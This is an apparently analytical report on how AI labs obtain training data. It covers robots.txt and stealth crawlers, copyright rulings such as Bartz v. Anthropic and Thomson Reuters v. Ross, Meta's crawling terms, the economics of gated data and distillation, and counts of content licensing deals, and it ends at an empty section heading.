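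### Facts that nobody wrote down

All of these methods work because ordinary training leaves a lot of information in the text unused. Better methods can extract more of it, but they can't add information about the world that the text never contained. This is an instance of the data processing inequality, a general result in information theory that processing data cannot increase the information it carries about its source.

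The limit matters less in mathematics and programming, where much of what a model needs follows from what is already written. An AI model can work out a missing step in a proof, and a computer can check it. But rewriting existing text can't reveal how patients at a particular hospital responded to a drug, what a company paid its suppliers, or why an engineer abandoned a design, if nobody recorded it in text the lab can read. To learn such things, a lab needs access to the people or organisations that know them.

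## What can labs still collect without permission?

Most of the text used to train today's models came from websites whose owners never agreed to that use. Owners can try to stop it by blocking crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, or by persuading courts and legislators that training requires consent. Either approach can turn public data into gated data, but so far neither works reliably.

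### Asking crawlers to stay away

The oldest tool is robots.txt, a text file that a website keeps at a standard address. It names crawlers and lists the parts of the site that each should avoid. A newspaper that doesn't want OpenAI to train on its articles can name GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, and disallow the whole site. The file doesn't block anything, so a crawler that ignores it gets the same pages as everyone else. It also doesn't affect copies that Common Crawl or anyone else made earlier.

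American copyright law hasn't given robots.txt much force either. The publisher Ziff Davis accused OpenAI of violating the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical controls on access to copyrighted works, by ignoring its robots.txt files. Federal judge Sidney Stein dismissed the claim, comparing the file to a "keep off the grass" sign, as *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?* recounts. Ziff Davis then tried to add allegations about industry practice and OpenAI's changes to GPTBot, but Stein (2025) rejected that version too in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*.

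Many website owners ask crawlers not to collect their content anyway. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), by Longpre, Mahari and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that audits AI datasets, compared current and older versions of the robots.txt files and terms of service of 14,000 web domains. These domains feed three open training sets, including C4, a filtered copy of Common Crawl. In a single year, new restrictions put at least 5% of C4's tokens completely off limits, including at least 28% of those from the most important and actively maintained sites. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4's tokens.

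Those figures measure what websites ask for. A lab that has already copied a page can keep training on the old version, so a lab that obeys the requests loses mainly new text, especially from the sites that publish the most of it.

### Blocking crawlers, and getting around the blocks

A website can also refuse to send its pages to crawlers. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers in July 2025. It also began testing a system that charges crawlers for each page. The magazine publisher People Inc. allows 38 bots and blocks tens of thousands of others every day.

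Login walls and paid interfaces restrict collection further. Reddit, for example, began charging heavy users of its data interface in 2023. A login also strengthens a website's legal position, because people who open an account agree to its terms. In 2024 a federal court found that Meta's terms did not prohibit Bright Data, a scraping company, from collecting public pages while logged out. The law firm Farella Braun + Martel's *Major Decision Affects Law of Scraping and Online Data Collection* concluded that the ruling, if it stood, would make scraping public social media pages much less risky.

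A website has to recognise a crawler before it can block it. Stealth crawlers pose as an ordinary Chrome browser and connect through home internet addresses, so they look like human readers. Digiday's *WTF is a stealth crawler?* reports that the security company Human Security found AI scraper traffic grew 597% between January and December 2025. Labs can also buy scraped content instead of running their own crawlers. By February 2026 the company TollBit had counted nearly 40 services that sell scraped web content to AI developers and other businesses, and all of them ignored robots.txt, according to Digiday's *WTF is the IAB’s AI Accountability for Publishers Act*.

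*UK news industry backs law to stop deceptive AI scraping* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the cloud company Fastly found that bots make up 49% of website traffic and that 99% of this bot traffic is unwanted or unverifiable. But "unverifiable" can include harmless bots, and Fastly, TollBit and Human Security all sell tools for managing bots. Much of the traffic also comes from AI systems looking up a page to answer a user's question. The numbers show that some bots get past publishers' blocks, but not how much text reaches training sets this way.

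Courts may take a technical barrier more seriously than a request not to scrape. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that, in a case brought by Reddit, a judge found it plausible that the AI search company Perplexity had conspired with data scrapers to bypass access controls and obtain Reddit's material. The judge only refused to dismiss the case, so Reddit still has to prove its claim.

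### A law against hidden crawlers

The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make it harder to disguise crawlers. It contains two bans, according to Brown (2026), in *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping*. One covers bots that access a site without disclosing their identity and purpose, in a way likely to damage or burden the site's technical or commercial operation. The other covers intentionally making a bot look human for use with generative AI. Operators would have to say in advance whether they wanted the content for training, search or something else. Each violation could cost up to $53,000, according to Stan (2026), in *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act*.

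The bill wouldn't require permission to train. A lab could still copy any page a website let its crawler access, as long as the crawler disclosed its name and purpose. But websites would know whom to block or charge, and a lab that disguised its crawler to get around those restrictions would risk penalties. The law would still be hard to enforce, because someone would have to trace a disguised crawler to its operator before anyone could fine the operator.

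Some journalists and researchers object because they also use bots that don't identify themselves. For example, a reporter checking whether a shop charges customers different prices might get misleading results if every request revealed the investigation. Three members of the House introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, and it was still in its first committee two months later. At the end of September, more than 300 news publishers went to Washington to lobby for it, according to Digiday's *Condé Nast, Hearst among 300 media execs to push federal ‘bad bots’*. New York's legislature passed a similar bill in June, limited to news sites.

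### What American courts have decided

To train on copyrighted text, a lab has to copy it. In the United States, labs defend this copying as fair use, which allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much the user copied, and the effect on the market for the original. A use with a new purpose is called transformative and is more likely to be ruled fair.

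| Case | Material | Decision on training |
|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic | Books | Fair use (trial court, June 2025) |
| Kadrey v. Meta | Books | Fair use, because the authors lacked evidence of market harm (trial court, June 2025) |
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross | Summaries of legal rulings | Not fair use (appeals court, September 2026) |
| New York Times v. OpenAI | News articles | None by early November 2026 |

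In the Anthropic case, Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on the books was fair use, but that Anthropic had broken the law by keeping more than 7 million pirated books in a "central library" that it would not necessarily use for training. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion rather than face a trial where damages could have reached hundreds of billions of dollars, according to The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*.

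Another judge gave the settlement final approval in July 2026. The Associated Press' *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026) reports that it covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and that authors or publishers have claimed 91% of them. The total equals about 15% of what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent in 2025. The settlement compensates authors for piracy, so it is a poor guide to what permission to train on a book should cost. Some authors and publishers opted out and are still suing.

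Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided the case against Meta. He also ruled for the AI company, but thought training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in many cases. His main concern was market dilution, where a model trained on novels can produce so many competing novels that human authors sell fewer, even if it never copies a sentence. Alsup had dismissed this worry, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would create more competing books. Meta won because the 13 authors who sued had presented no useful evidence of dilution, so other authors could do better with the same argument if they had stronger evidence.

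The Ross case produced the first federal appeals court decision on AI training. Ross Intelligence built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' subscription service. Ross trained it on about 25,000 memos that a contractor wrote using thousands of Westlaw's headnotes, its editors' short summaries of points of law in court rulings. The rulings themselves are free for anyone to copy. On September 29, 2026, the court held that Ross's use was not fair, because its product served the same purpose as Westlaw and Ross could have trained on the rulings instead. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote, as quoted in National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*.

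The ruling has limited reach because Ross's system only found existing passages and wrote nothing new. The judges called the case "no more than an ordinary copyright case", according to National Law Review's *Headnote to Self*, and left generative AI for other courts. But the ruling could still matter to every lab because, as Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* explains, the judges found that losing a developing market for licensing headnotes as training data harmed Thomson Reuters.

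Judges Alsup and Chhabria had both rejected the argument that lost licence fees count as harm. The objection is that this argument is circular, since a publisher loses a fee only if the law already entitles it to one. The reply is that labs are already buying such licences, so a market for them exists.

### The New York Times case

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, and other news organisations have since joined. Together they claim infringement of 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Stein, the judge who ruled on robots.txt, is also hearing this case. Both sides have asked him to decide the fair-use question without a trial, but he had not ruled by early November.

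The Justice Department backed OpenAI on September 1, writing that the benefits of such training "far outweigh any competitive harm", according to Boston 25 News' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case*. Several outside briefs supporting OpenAI also attack the market-dilution theory.

The publishers' best evidence may be what the companies' executives wrote. Filings unsealed on September 17 quote Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, describing OpenAI's products as "largely substitutive" for publishers' work, which bears directly on market harm, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Microsoft executives' quotes on AI training threaten copyright defense*. The publishers also say that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied "ah nice" when told that staff had found a way around the Times' paywall. If OpenAI used that workaround to collect articles, some of the disputed text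 was already behind a paywall when OpenAI took it.

Microsoft replied that its chief executive's remarks about changing reading habits should not be confused with legal conclusions. Some lawyers interviewed for Digiday's *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* think the documents destroy the fair-use argument, while others consider them damaging but not decisive. Turley was describing a product that answers questions about the news, so a judge could find that the answers compete with newspapers and still decide that training on old articles is fair.

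### Buying books and scanning them

Anthropic also obtained books legally by buying millions of printed copies, cutting off their bindings, scanning the pages and throwing the paper away. TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026) notes that Alsup approved of this as well. Anthropic had paid for each copy, replaced it with one digital file and not shared the file.

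Labs can collect printed books more freely than e-books. E-book sellers usually attach licence terms that can forbid copying, but someone who buys a printed book generally doesn't sign a contract with the publisher. Even if a publisher refuses to sell to a lab, the lab can buy the book second-hand.

Scanning books is slow, but it can supply a useful amount of long, edited text, which is rare on the web. If a book averages 100,000 words, or about 130,000 tokens, a million books would provide 130 billion tokens, less than 0.3% of the largest disclosed training set. Google estimated in 2010 that the world had about 130 million different books. Scanning all of them would provide roughly 17 trillion tokens, about a third of that training set, but no lab could buy them all because many survive only in libraries.

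This route depends on one trial judge's ruling, which other courts don't have to follow. It also works only for things that publishers sell in print, so labs can't use it to get a hospital's records or a company's source code.

### Europe and Britain

Under a 2019 European Union directive, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for text and data mining unless the rights holder has opted out, which for online material must be done in a machine-readable way. A signal that is only a request in the United States can therefore be legally binding in the EU. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training data. In November 2026, a European Commission spokesperson said the Commission had asked some developers for details of their training material, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta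 pauses rules that critics say could let it scrape news sites* (2026).

An opt-out is useful only if it stays attached to the text. When someone copies an article to another website, the new page may not carry the original publisher's opt-out. The OECD's *From scraping to ethical sharing* (2026) describes opt-out systems, licensing and other existing measures as partial remedies that are hard to standardise or use at scale.

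Britain's exception for text and data mining, passed in 2014, covers only non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed a broader exception with an opt-out, similar to the EU's, which musicians, authors and publishers strongly opposed. But copyright law is national, so a lab can reduce its exposure to a strict country's rules by training its models elsewhere.

### Meta's commercial terms

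In October 2026, Meta tried to get website owners' consent through its terms of service. The new terms would have let Meta crawl websites associated with any business that used its products, even one that only had a Facebook page, and use the content to "train" its products, among other purposes. Search Engine Journal's *Meta's New Terms Expand Crawling Rights Beyond Advertisers* explains that a business that disagreed could stop using Meta's products for business. The vast majority of digital publishers have business accounts with Meta, so few could have refused without losing access to readers.

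Meta said it wanted accurate information about products for sale and was not planning to scrape news sites. After protests, it removed the word "train" and limited the clause to advertising and business products. Legal experts still thought the new wording allowed Meta to scrape news sites with few restrictions, according to Engadget's *Meta tweaks its new terms of service after backlash against scraping*. The clause also allowed Meta to create "test credentials" to reach pages, and some publishers feared it could use these to get past paywalls.

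On October 28 a Norwegian court suspended Meta's new AI training terms at the request of 180 media companies. Two days later Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, began investigating whether Meta was abusing a dominant position (CMA, 2026). Cole (2026) reports in *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta’s New AI Training Terms. Now, They’re On Pause* that Meta first delayed the terms to November 20 and then paused them without setting a new date.

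Meta's advertising terms of August 2025 remain in force after the pause, as Southern (2026) points out in *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20*. Those terms already let Meta crawl the websites of businesses that place ads, for purposes that include "research and training". A publisher that advertises on Facebook may therefore have agreed, without noticing, to let Meta use its website for training.

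Maria Pallante, head of the Association of American Publishers, argued that Meta, by asking for consent, had implicitly acknowledged needing it. That doesn't quite follow, because a company that expects to win on fair use could still want a contract, which would avoid a lawsuit and help in countries without a fair-use defence.

### What a training licence is worth

These rules largely determine what a website owner can charge for a training licence, which is permission to use content to train a model. Suppose the content is worth $V$ to a lab. Getting it without a licence costs $c$, and there is a probability $p$ that the lab later has to pay an amount $D$ in court. The most the lab should pay for a licence is

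$$\min(V,\ c + pD)$$

Suppose a book is worth $5,000 to a lab, costs $20 to buy and scan, and would cost another $3,000 if the lab lost in court. If the lab thinks it has a 20% chance of losing, it should pay up to $620 for a licence. That maximum would fall to $20 if the courts established that training is fair use. It would rise to $3,020 if they established that it isn't, or higher if a court could also order the lab to stop using the model.

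The more material labs can legally train on without consent, the less a licence is worth. While the law is unsettled, labs and rights holders both have a reason to make a deal. The Brazilian newspaper Folha, for example, settled its lawsuit against OpenAI by signing an agreement with the company. But licences can weaken the labs' position in court. David Buttle, who founded a coalition of publishers that license content to AI companies, argues that the existing deals prove the content has a market price. If courts accept that argument, each licence a lab buys makes it harder for the lab to claim that its unlicensed training harms no market.

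If a lab has no lawful way to reach some content, the owner can charge up to the content's full value to the lab, $V$, however the courts rule on fair use. Fair use can excuse copying, but it doesn't require anyone to give the lab a file or an account. A publisher that expects the labs to win in court therefore has more reason to put its new work behind a login.

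## Why might gated data become scarcer than public data?

There is far more gated data than public data. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) estimates that roughly 99% of the world's data is in private databases, behind logins or in specialist collections. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, the volume of digitised data doubles every two years, a growth rate of about 41% a year. The public web grows by at most 10% a year.

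Gated data can be scarcer than public data because it is harder for labs to get. Any lab can run a crawler that copies billions of public pages, but getting gated data takes a separate agreement with each holder, who can refuse, raise the price or sell to only one lab. Will DePue, who recently left OpenAI, argues in *A Stargate for Data* (2026) that the pace of automation will depend on how fast labs can collect such data, and that labs with exclusive data will gain a lasting advantage.

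### What is behind the gates

| Kind of data | What it could teach a model | What keeps labs out |
|---|---|---|
| Publishers' archives | Facts and long, edited writing that the open web lacks | Paywalls and licence terms |
| Company records | How people finish long tasks, including their mistakes and corrections | Confidentiality and privacy |
| User interactions | What people ask for and which answers work | Contracts with business customers |
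| Scientific and medical records | Failed experiments, and how patients respond to treatment | Trade secrets and patient privacy |
| Unwritten know-how | The judgment experts use without explaining it | Nobody has recorded it |

Google paid $10 million for the company records of Spirit Airlines, an American carrier that shut down in May 2026, to train AI models. The archive includes an estimated 100 million emails and half a billion Microsoft Teams messages, according to Smalley (2026), in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google*. A contractor has to remove names but keep the links between particular emails, IT tickets and code changes, according to HotHardware's *Google Scavenges The Corpse Of Spirit Airlines To Train AI*. Those links let a model follow a problem from the first complaint to the repair, which web pages rarely show.

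Such an archive adds little to the total amount of text. If an email averages 200 tokens and a Teams message 30, Spirit's messages come to about 35 billion tokens, or about 0.07% of the largest disclosed training set. Labs want company records for the kind of work recorded in them, so the date when public text runs out matters less here.

Futurism's *Whale Fall* asks whether records from a company that went out of business are good training data. That probably depends on the task. Spirit's staff could handle IT tickets well while the airline lost money, but a model trained on the airline's archive might learn bad pricing or route planning practices.

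Some scientific data cannot be bought because it does not exist yet. Maini (2026), in *Periodic Labs*, a profile of an AI science startup, points out that nobody can know whether a compound superconducts at a given temperature without running an experiment, and that most such experiments have never been run. Researchers also rarely publish negative results, so a model trained on published papers learns mostly from successes. Laboratories' private records could correct part of that bias.

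Unwritten know-how is even harder to obtain, because there is no file for a lab to license. Someone has to write it down first, usually an expert paid by the lab.

### Every lab has the same web

DePue thinks frontier models have felt so alike because labs trained them on mostly the same web pages. Labs also buy similar chips, so exclusive data is one of the few inputs that could set a model apart. In a 2023 post quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *The Salience of Data*, OpenAI engineer James Betker wrote that almost any model that is large enough and trained for long enough on the same dataset ends up the same, whatever its design.

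Labs can get different results from the same web. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *Rethinking the Data Moat*, attributes the vast majority of improvements in pretraining data to learning which text is good and the tedious work of filtering it. On this view, a lab could stay ahead by selecting data better, even if it had no data that its rivals lacked. But filtering can't supply documents that were never online, so Greenblatt's point is stronger for general ability than for specialist work.

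Labs already treat their choice of data as a competitive secret. After Meta bought its stake in Scale, other labs cut back their work with Scale so that Meta wouldn't see which data they wanted most, according to SemiAnalysis.

### Are models weak because data is private?

DePue says the subjects AI systems handle badly are almost always ones the web covers poorly, where the data is private, expensive or missing. DePue argues that if labs had equally good training data for accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks, frontier models would surely be as good at them as they are at programming.

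But programming also has the advantage that a computer can run a program and check whether it works, so a model can practise millions of times and get a reliable score. Nobody can check legal advice that way. In a talk summarised by MBI Deep Dives, Meta researcher Shuchao Bi said that models learn efficiently by trial and error where a perfect simulator exists, as in coding and mathematics, but not in fields such as biology. Some of the weakness that DePue attributes to data being private may come from the lack of an easy way to check answers.

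A test by the hedge fund Bridgewater suggests that private examples matter too. In June 2026 it reported that frontier models scored around 50% on document-analysis tasks its investors found trivial, and under 80% even with instructions its experts wrote. Bridgewater then trained an open-weight Chinese model on examples its experts labelled, and that model scored 84.7%. The model apparently learned some judgment from the experts' decisions that they couldn't put into instructions. The test covered only six tasks at one firm.

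### Negotiating for each dataset

The Spirit sale shows how much work it can take to acquire one dataset. The flight attendants' union objected in court, 121 federal lawmakers criticised the deal, and a privacy ombudsman reviewed it for the bankruptcy court. Google agreed to leave out medical data, drug and alcohol test results, safety and disciplinary records, and identity documents. It also accepted an independent review of the data after names were removed. The union withdrew its objection on November 9, and the judge approved the sale eight days later.

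Spirit had no future business to protect, but a working airline would also have to consider what its rivals could learn, how its passengers would react and whether an AI company might one day compete with it. Many companies will probably refuse without discussing a price.

Middlemen can make buying data much faster, at least from small sellers. Micro1, a startup that sells training data to AI labs, told the bankruptcy court that it had completed more than 50 data purchases in 45 days, according to *Little-known AI startup Micro1 tries to trump Google's bid* (Shao, 2026). SimpleClosure, which helps startups shut down, says it has handled nearly 100 such deals in a year. These numbers weaken the claim that each dataset needs a long negotiation, but they are weak evidence about hospitals, banks or large companies that are still in business.

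The buyer also affects how many labs can use the data. Micro1 offered more than Google for Spirit's archive and planned to pass the cleaned records on to several AI labs. If it had won, those labs could all have used the same emails.

### Can labs find substitutes?

A data holder has less power to refuse access or raise its price if someone else has similar data. Abbott (2026), in *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance*, argues that people confuse valuable data with indispensable data. A developer who can't get one dataset may be able to license another, generate synthetic examples, or connect the model to a customer's own records when it answers a question. Abbott opposes early regulation of AI data, but the economic point doesn't depend on that position.

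Suppose learning how airlines handle cancelled flights is worth $50 million to a lab, and each airline would sell its records for as little as $5 million. If ten airlines have equally useful records, they compete and the price falls towards $5 million. If only one has what the lab needs, it can ask for nearly $50 million.

The argument for scarcity applies much better to rare facts than to ordinary office work. Only the company that ran a failed drug trial has the full results. But almost any large company's messages could teach a model how people schedule meetings and chase approvals, so no single company can charge much for them.

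### The last piece of a job

DePue expects data to become more valuable as labs move into more obscure fields, although one might expect labs to buy the best data first and pay less for the rest. DePue's reason is that when every part of a task has to work, one weak part can ruin the whole. Economists call this O-ring logic, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

If a task has 50 steps and all of them have to go right, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes the task 36% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 61% of the time, and at 99.9%, 95% of the time. A dataset that removes a small, rare error can therefore turn a model that needs constant checking into one that can work alone.

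How much this is worth depends on whether a few people can easily take over the remaining work. Suppose 100 employees each earn $100,000 a year and an AI system can do 99% of each job. If the company can assign the remaining 1% of every job to one person, data that trains the system to do the rest saves one salary. If all 100 employees have to stay because difficult cases arise without warning, the same data saves $10 million a year. DePue's argument is strong for jobs of the second kind, such as those where someone must respond immediately, and much weaker for jobs where difficult cases can wait.

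### Can rivals copy the advantage?

Labs have previously matched advantages that rivals gained from special data. From the New World's *Why You're Wrong About AI Data* gives two examples. Human feedback gave ChatGPT its friendly manner, and indexed search data let Perplexity's models use the web. Every major lab now has a friendly assistant, and almost all have search. A lab that copies a feature has an easier job because it can see what works and skip the failed attempts. But anyone could see these features by using the products, while a rival can't work out a company's unpublished test results just by knowing that they exist.

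Distillation is a more direct route for rivals, who can buy access to a lab's model and train their own models on its outputs. The blogger nickmvincent notes that AI outputs are economically much like training data, since both are mostly files that people can copy. AI companies may therefore come to share publishers' interest in protecting such material.

Distillation needs little data. Epoch AI calculates that DeepSeek transferred the reasoning skills of its R1 model to smaller models with about 4 billion tokens, from 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each. MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude, 25 times as much. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens. Its training combined distillation with other methods, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving.

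The skill a model gains depends on its size. The table compares R1 with smaller Qwen models trained on its outputs. AIME and MATH test competition mathematics, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
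| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest distilled model kept most of R1's score on MATH but scored little above the 25% expected from guessing on GPQA. A lab that judged distillation by MATH alone would greatly overestimate how well the method works.

Epoch AI sees other limits, which matter especially for gated data. OpenAI's "mini" models, which are probably distilled from larger ones, often do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts. Learning to reason across many kinds of tasks also usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning. And a lab can keep its best model to itself or offer it only to selected customers.

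A developer that distills a rival's model also learns only what its questions cover. If the model learned about a rare drug reaction from exclusive hospital records, the developer would have to ask about that reaction to find out about it. Distillation is therefore likely to spread obscure facts more slowly than general ways of working.

### Cheaper for the second buyer

Rivals may also be able to buy the original data later. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, compares the data industry to chip manufacturing, where the first customers pay for an expensive new process. A few leading American labs pay enormous sums for new datasets and training environments, and the labs close behind them, many of them Chinese, buy the same products later at a steep discount. If so, an early buyer would be paying mainly for a head start.

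Lambert gives no prices, and Chinese labs may not rely much on such purchases. The blogger tomwong001 says in *The data industry is still immature* that these labs find outside data relatively poor and usually prefer to build their own. Discounts are also more likely for products that vendors make for sale. A hospital or bank has no particular reason to cut its price for a second lab, and an exclusive contract could forbid that second sale altogether.

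Data can lose value even if nobody resells it. The AI newsletter writer andersonbcdefg argues that once models have learned a skill, the data used to teach it becomes almost worthless, because the models can generate unlimited cheap examples. This is plausible for skills such as operating a website or formatting a spreadsheet, but it doesn't apply to new facts, such as this year's clinical results, which a model can't derive from its training data.

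The gap between leading labs and their followers doesn't yet suggest that exclusive data gives a large advantage. According to Epoch AI's capabilities index, the best open-weight models have been four months behind closed ones on average since January 2026. SemiAnalysis found that with each generation of AI, open models took half as long to catch up with the first closed model. Abbott notes that the gap on some benchmarks had earlier narrowed from 8.04% to 1.70% between January 2024 and February 2025, and argues that it would have held steady or widened if data advantages were decisive.

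These comparisons mostly cover general knowledge, mathematics and coding, for which a lot of data is public, so they provide little evidence about fields with less public data. Lambert expects open models to struggle more as the leading labs move into accounting, law and healthcare, but says there is very limited evidence on how models compare in those fields.

More efficient training could reduce how much gated data labs need. It could also make labs willing to pay more for each collection, because their models would learn more from it.

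### The data customers hand over

Labs already receive a lot of gated data, because businesses enter it into the labs' products. A law firm uploads contracts, a software company pastes in its code, and a bank asks for an analysis of a planned investment. If labs could train on all this data, they would hardly need to buy company records.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's business contracts limit how they can use customers' content, according to the terms quoted in *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition* (Dinneen and Vagle, 2026). OpenAI promises not to use this content "to develop or improve the Services" unless the customer explicitly agrees. Anthropic's commercial terms bar it from training models on customers' content.

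Dinneen and Vagle find the promises unclear in some cases. Suppose a law firm asks a model to review a contract. The uploaded contract and the model's answer are clearly customer content. But if the lab's software also produces an anonymous summary of the firm's activity for the lab's own use, that summary may not count as customer content. It is also unclear whether the lab could use the contract to build a test for future models, adjust the instructions its models receive or train a separate safety filter.

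Customers would struggle to notice a breach, because only the lab knows what it trained on. Labs can also usually change their terms without the customer's agreement. Until March 2023, OpenAI trained by default on prompts from business customers who used its API. Anthropic didn't offer its Fable 5 model to customers who wanted none of their data retained, saying that it needed the data for safety work and would not train on it.

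The larger fear is that a lab will learn a customer's business and then compete with that customer. Dinneen and Vagle say it is unclear whether any lab does this, but they think labs have a strong motive because their valuations are based on expectations of rapid growth into new markets. Companies in software, law and finance are the most exposed because what their employees type into the model is close to what the companies sell.

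American law would offer such a customer little help. To win a trade-secret case, the customer would have to identify a specific secret, but much of the data's value may lie in patterns across thousands of ordinary prompts. An antitrust case would also be difficult, because the lab and the customer aren't competitors until the lab enters the customer's market, and a court would probably then see the lab's product as healthy competition. Dinneen and Vagle suggest that contracts should list what a lab may do with customer data and forbid everything else.

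This fear can make data scarcer even if it is unfounded, because worried companies share less. A reader commenting on DePue's essay expects most large companies with valuable data to insist that the lab keep none of it, and to switch suppliers at the first sign of evasion. The commenter also says many publishers who sold training rights in 2023 and 2024 now regret it, but names none.

The business terms don't cover people who use chatbots and coding tools on individual plans. One theory in *The Salience of Data* is that the many such people who use Claude Code produce coding data, which improves the product and attracts more users, who produce more data. By the same theory, SpaceXAI is in a strong position because it bought Cursor, a popular coding tool. But a product's user numbers overstate how much data its maker can learn from, because business customers' code is excluded unless they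 agree. The article also notes that Claude Code's lead was less than a year old and that OpenAI's Codex was gaining on it.

### Training where the data already is

Companies may be able to get a model that understands their data without handing the data over. The commenter on DePue's essay proposes models that learn on the job inside the owner's systems and send nothing back to the lab. Bridgewater's experiment was a simple version of this. The company trained a model whose weights it could download and kept the result. By its own account, the model cost about a fourteenth as much to run as frontier models would have.

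If this becomes common, gated data could remain scarce for labs without slowing automation much. A bank would get a model trained on its procedures without adding them to the training data for the lab's next general model. But each company would have to do its own training, and a model trained at one bank wouldn't be trained on mistakes made at a hundred others. DePue's case for large-scale collection is strongest where each company has too few examples, as with rare diseases or unusual equipment failures.

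A lab that runs the model on its own servers might still benefit. Dinneen and Vagle warn that with continual learning, in which a model updates itself as people use it, a lab could absorb what customers know without storing any of their documents. A promise to delete data would then offer little protection unless the contract also said who owns the updated model.

### What evidence would settle it?

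If exclusive data gives labs a lasting advantage, their models should become less alike. DePue already sees this divergence in OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity, and attributes much recent progress to carefully collected text and custom practice tasks. But labs can commission such tasks without buying private records, so the two leads are much weaker evidence that data holders have power over the labs than that data matters.

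A better sign would be a lab that gained exclusive data in one field, moved ahead there and stayed ahead for much longer than the usual four months. Rivals should then take longer to catch up in medicine or accounting than in coding. If they caught up at about the same speed in every field, exclusive data would give a lab little more than a temporary lead.

Labs could test whether datasets are interchangeable by training a model on one insurer's records, adding a second insurer's, and measuring how much the model improves at a third insurer's work. A small gain would mean that insurers have little power to raise prices, because a lab would need records from only one or two of them. If each new insurer's records produced a large gain, that would support DePue's view.

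Renewal prices would help show whether gated data is becoming scarcer. In *LLM Data Sales*, magis argues that an archive's training value lies almost entirely in its size and history. Most of the value of a question-and-answer site such as Quora, for example, is in questions people have already answered. A lab that has trained on them has little reason to pay the same again for a few more, so renewals should normally be cheaper. If labs paid more to renew access to an archive that had barely grown, that would be strong evidence that they couldn't replace it. The comparison has to exclude fees for letting a chatbot look up current articles, because a lab must keep paying those for as long as it offers the service.

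## How much training material do licensing deals supply?

Licensing deals supply very little training material by volume. AI companies have signed about a hundred publicly known content deals since 2023, and all the text they cover would probably make up only a few per cent of the largest disclosed training set. Some of the deals are live-access licences, which supply no training material and only let a finished model look content up and use it in an answer.

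### The record and its gaps

No public register of these deals exists, so the counts come from people who collect announcements and press reports. Rob Kelly, who used to run the publisher CMP Media's content licensing business, has kept a spreadsheet of deals since January 2023. It contained 91 in June 2026, according to Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026), and 99 by September, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026).

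| Year | New deals | Deals with live access or attribution |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 12 | 2 |
| 2024 | 28 | 11 |
| 2025 | Fewer than in 2024 | 18 |
| 2026 (Kelly's June projection) | 36 | 34 |

OpenAI had signed 24 of the 91 deals, almost twice as many as Microsoft or Meta. News organisations were the sellers in 48 deals, music and audio companies in 16, and image and video companies in 12. The sellers with the most deals were the picture library Shutterstock (seven), Wikipedia's parent foundation Wikimedia (six) and Reddit (five).

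Other trackers have different totals because they count different things. *AI Licensing Deal Tracker* (Logue, 2026) recorded more than 90 deals by June, including sales to makers of specialised professional software. *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (Everything-PR, 2026) listed just over 40 in late November. A single entry can also cover hundreds of publications. Google's News AI pilot, for example, pays more than 400. The number of deals is therefore a poor guide to how much text the labs received.

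Most deals have no public price. Only about one in five on Everything-PR's list has a dollar figure, and those mostly involve the largest publishers. The parties often don't disclose what the content is for, either. When CNN signed with Google in October 2026, it didn't disclose the price, name the products that would use its reporting or say whether Google could train on it, according to TheWrap's *CNN Strikes Multiyear AI Content Deal With Google*.

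Many deals never become public. JC Cangilla, who used to negotiate content deals for Meta, told Kelly there could be 50 to 100 private deals for every public one. With 99 public deals, that would mean roughly 5,000 to 10,000 private ones. The ratio is a guess, but private deals do exist. In 2024 the chief executive of Thomson Reuters said the company had sold Reuters news to several AI companies for training, but did not name them.

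Estimates of the market's size don't help much because they conflict. Quartz, a business news site, cites one firm that valued the entire market for AI training datasets at $3.59 billion in 2025 and another that valued dataset licensing alone at $4.8 billion. Either the firms define their markets differently or at least one estimate is badly wrong.

### What the main deals cover

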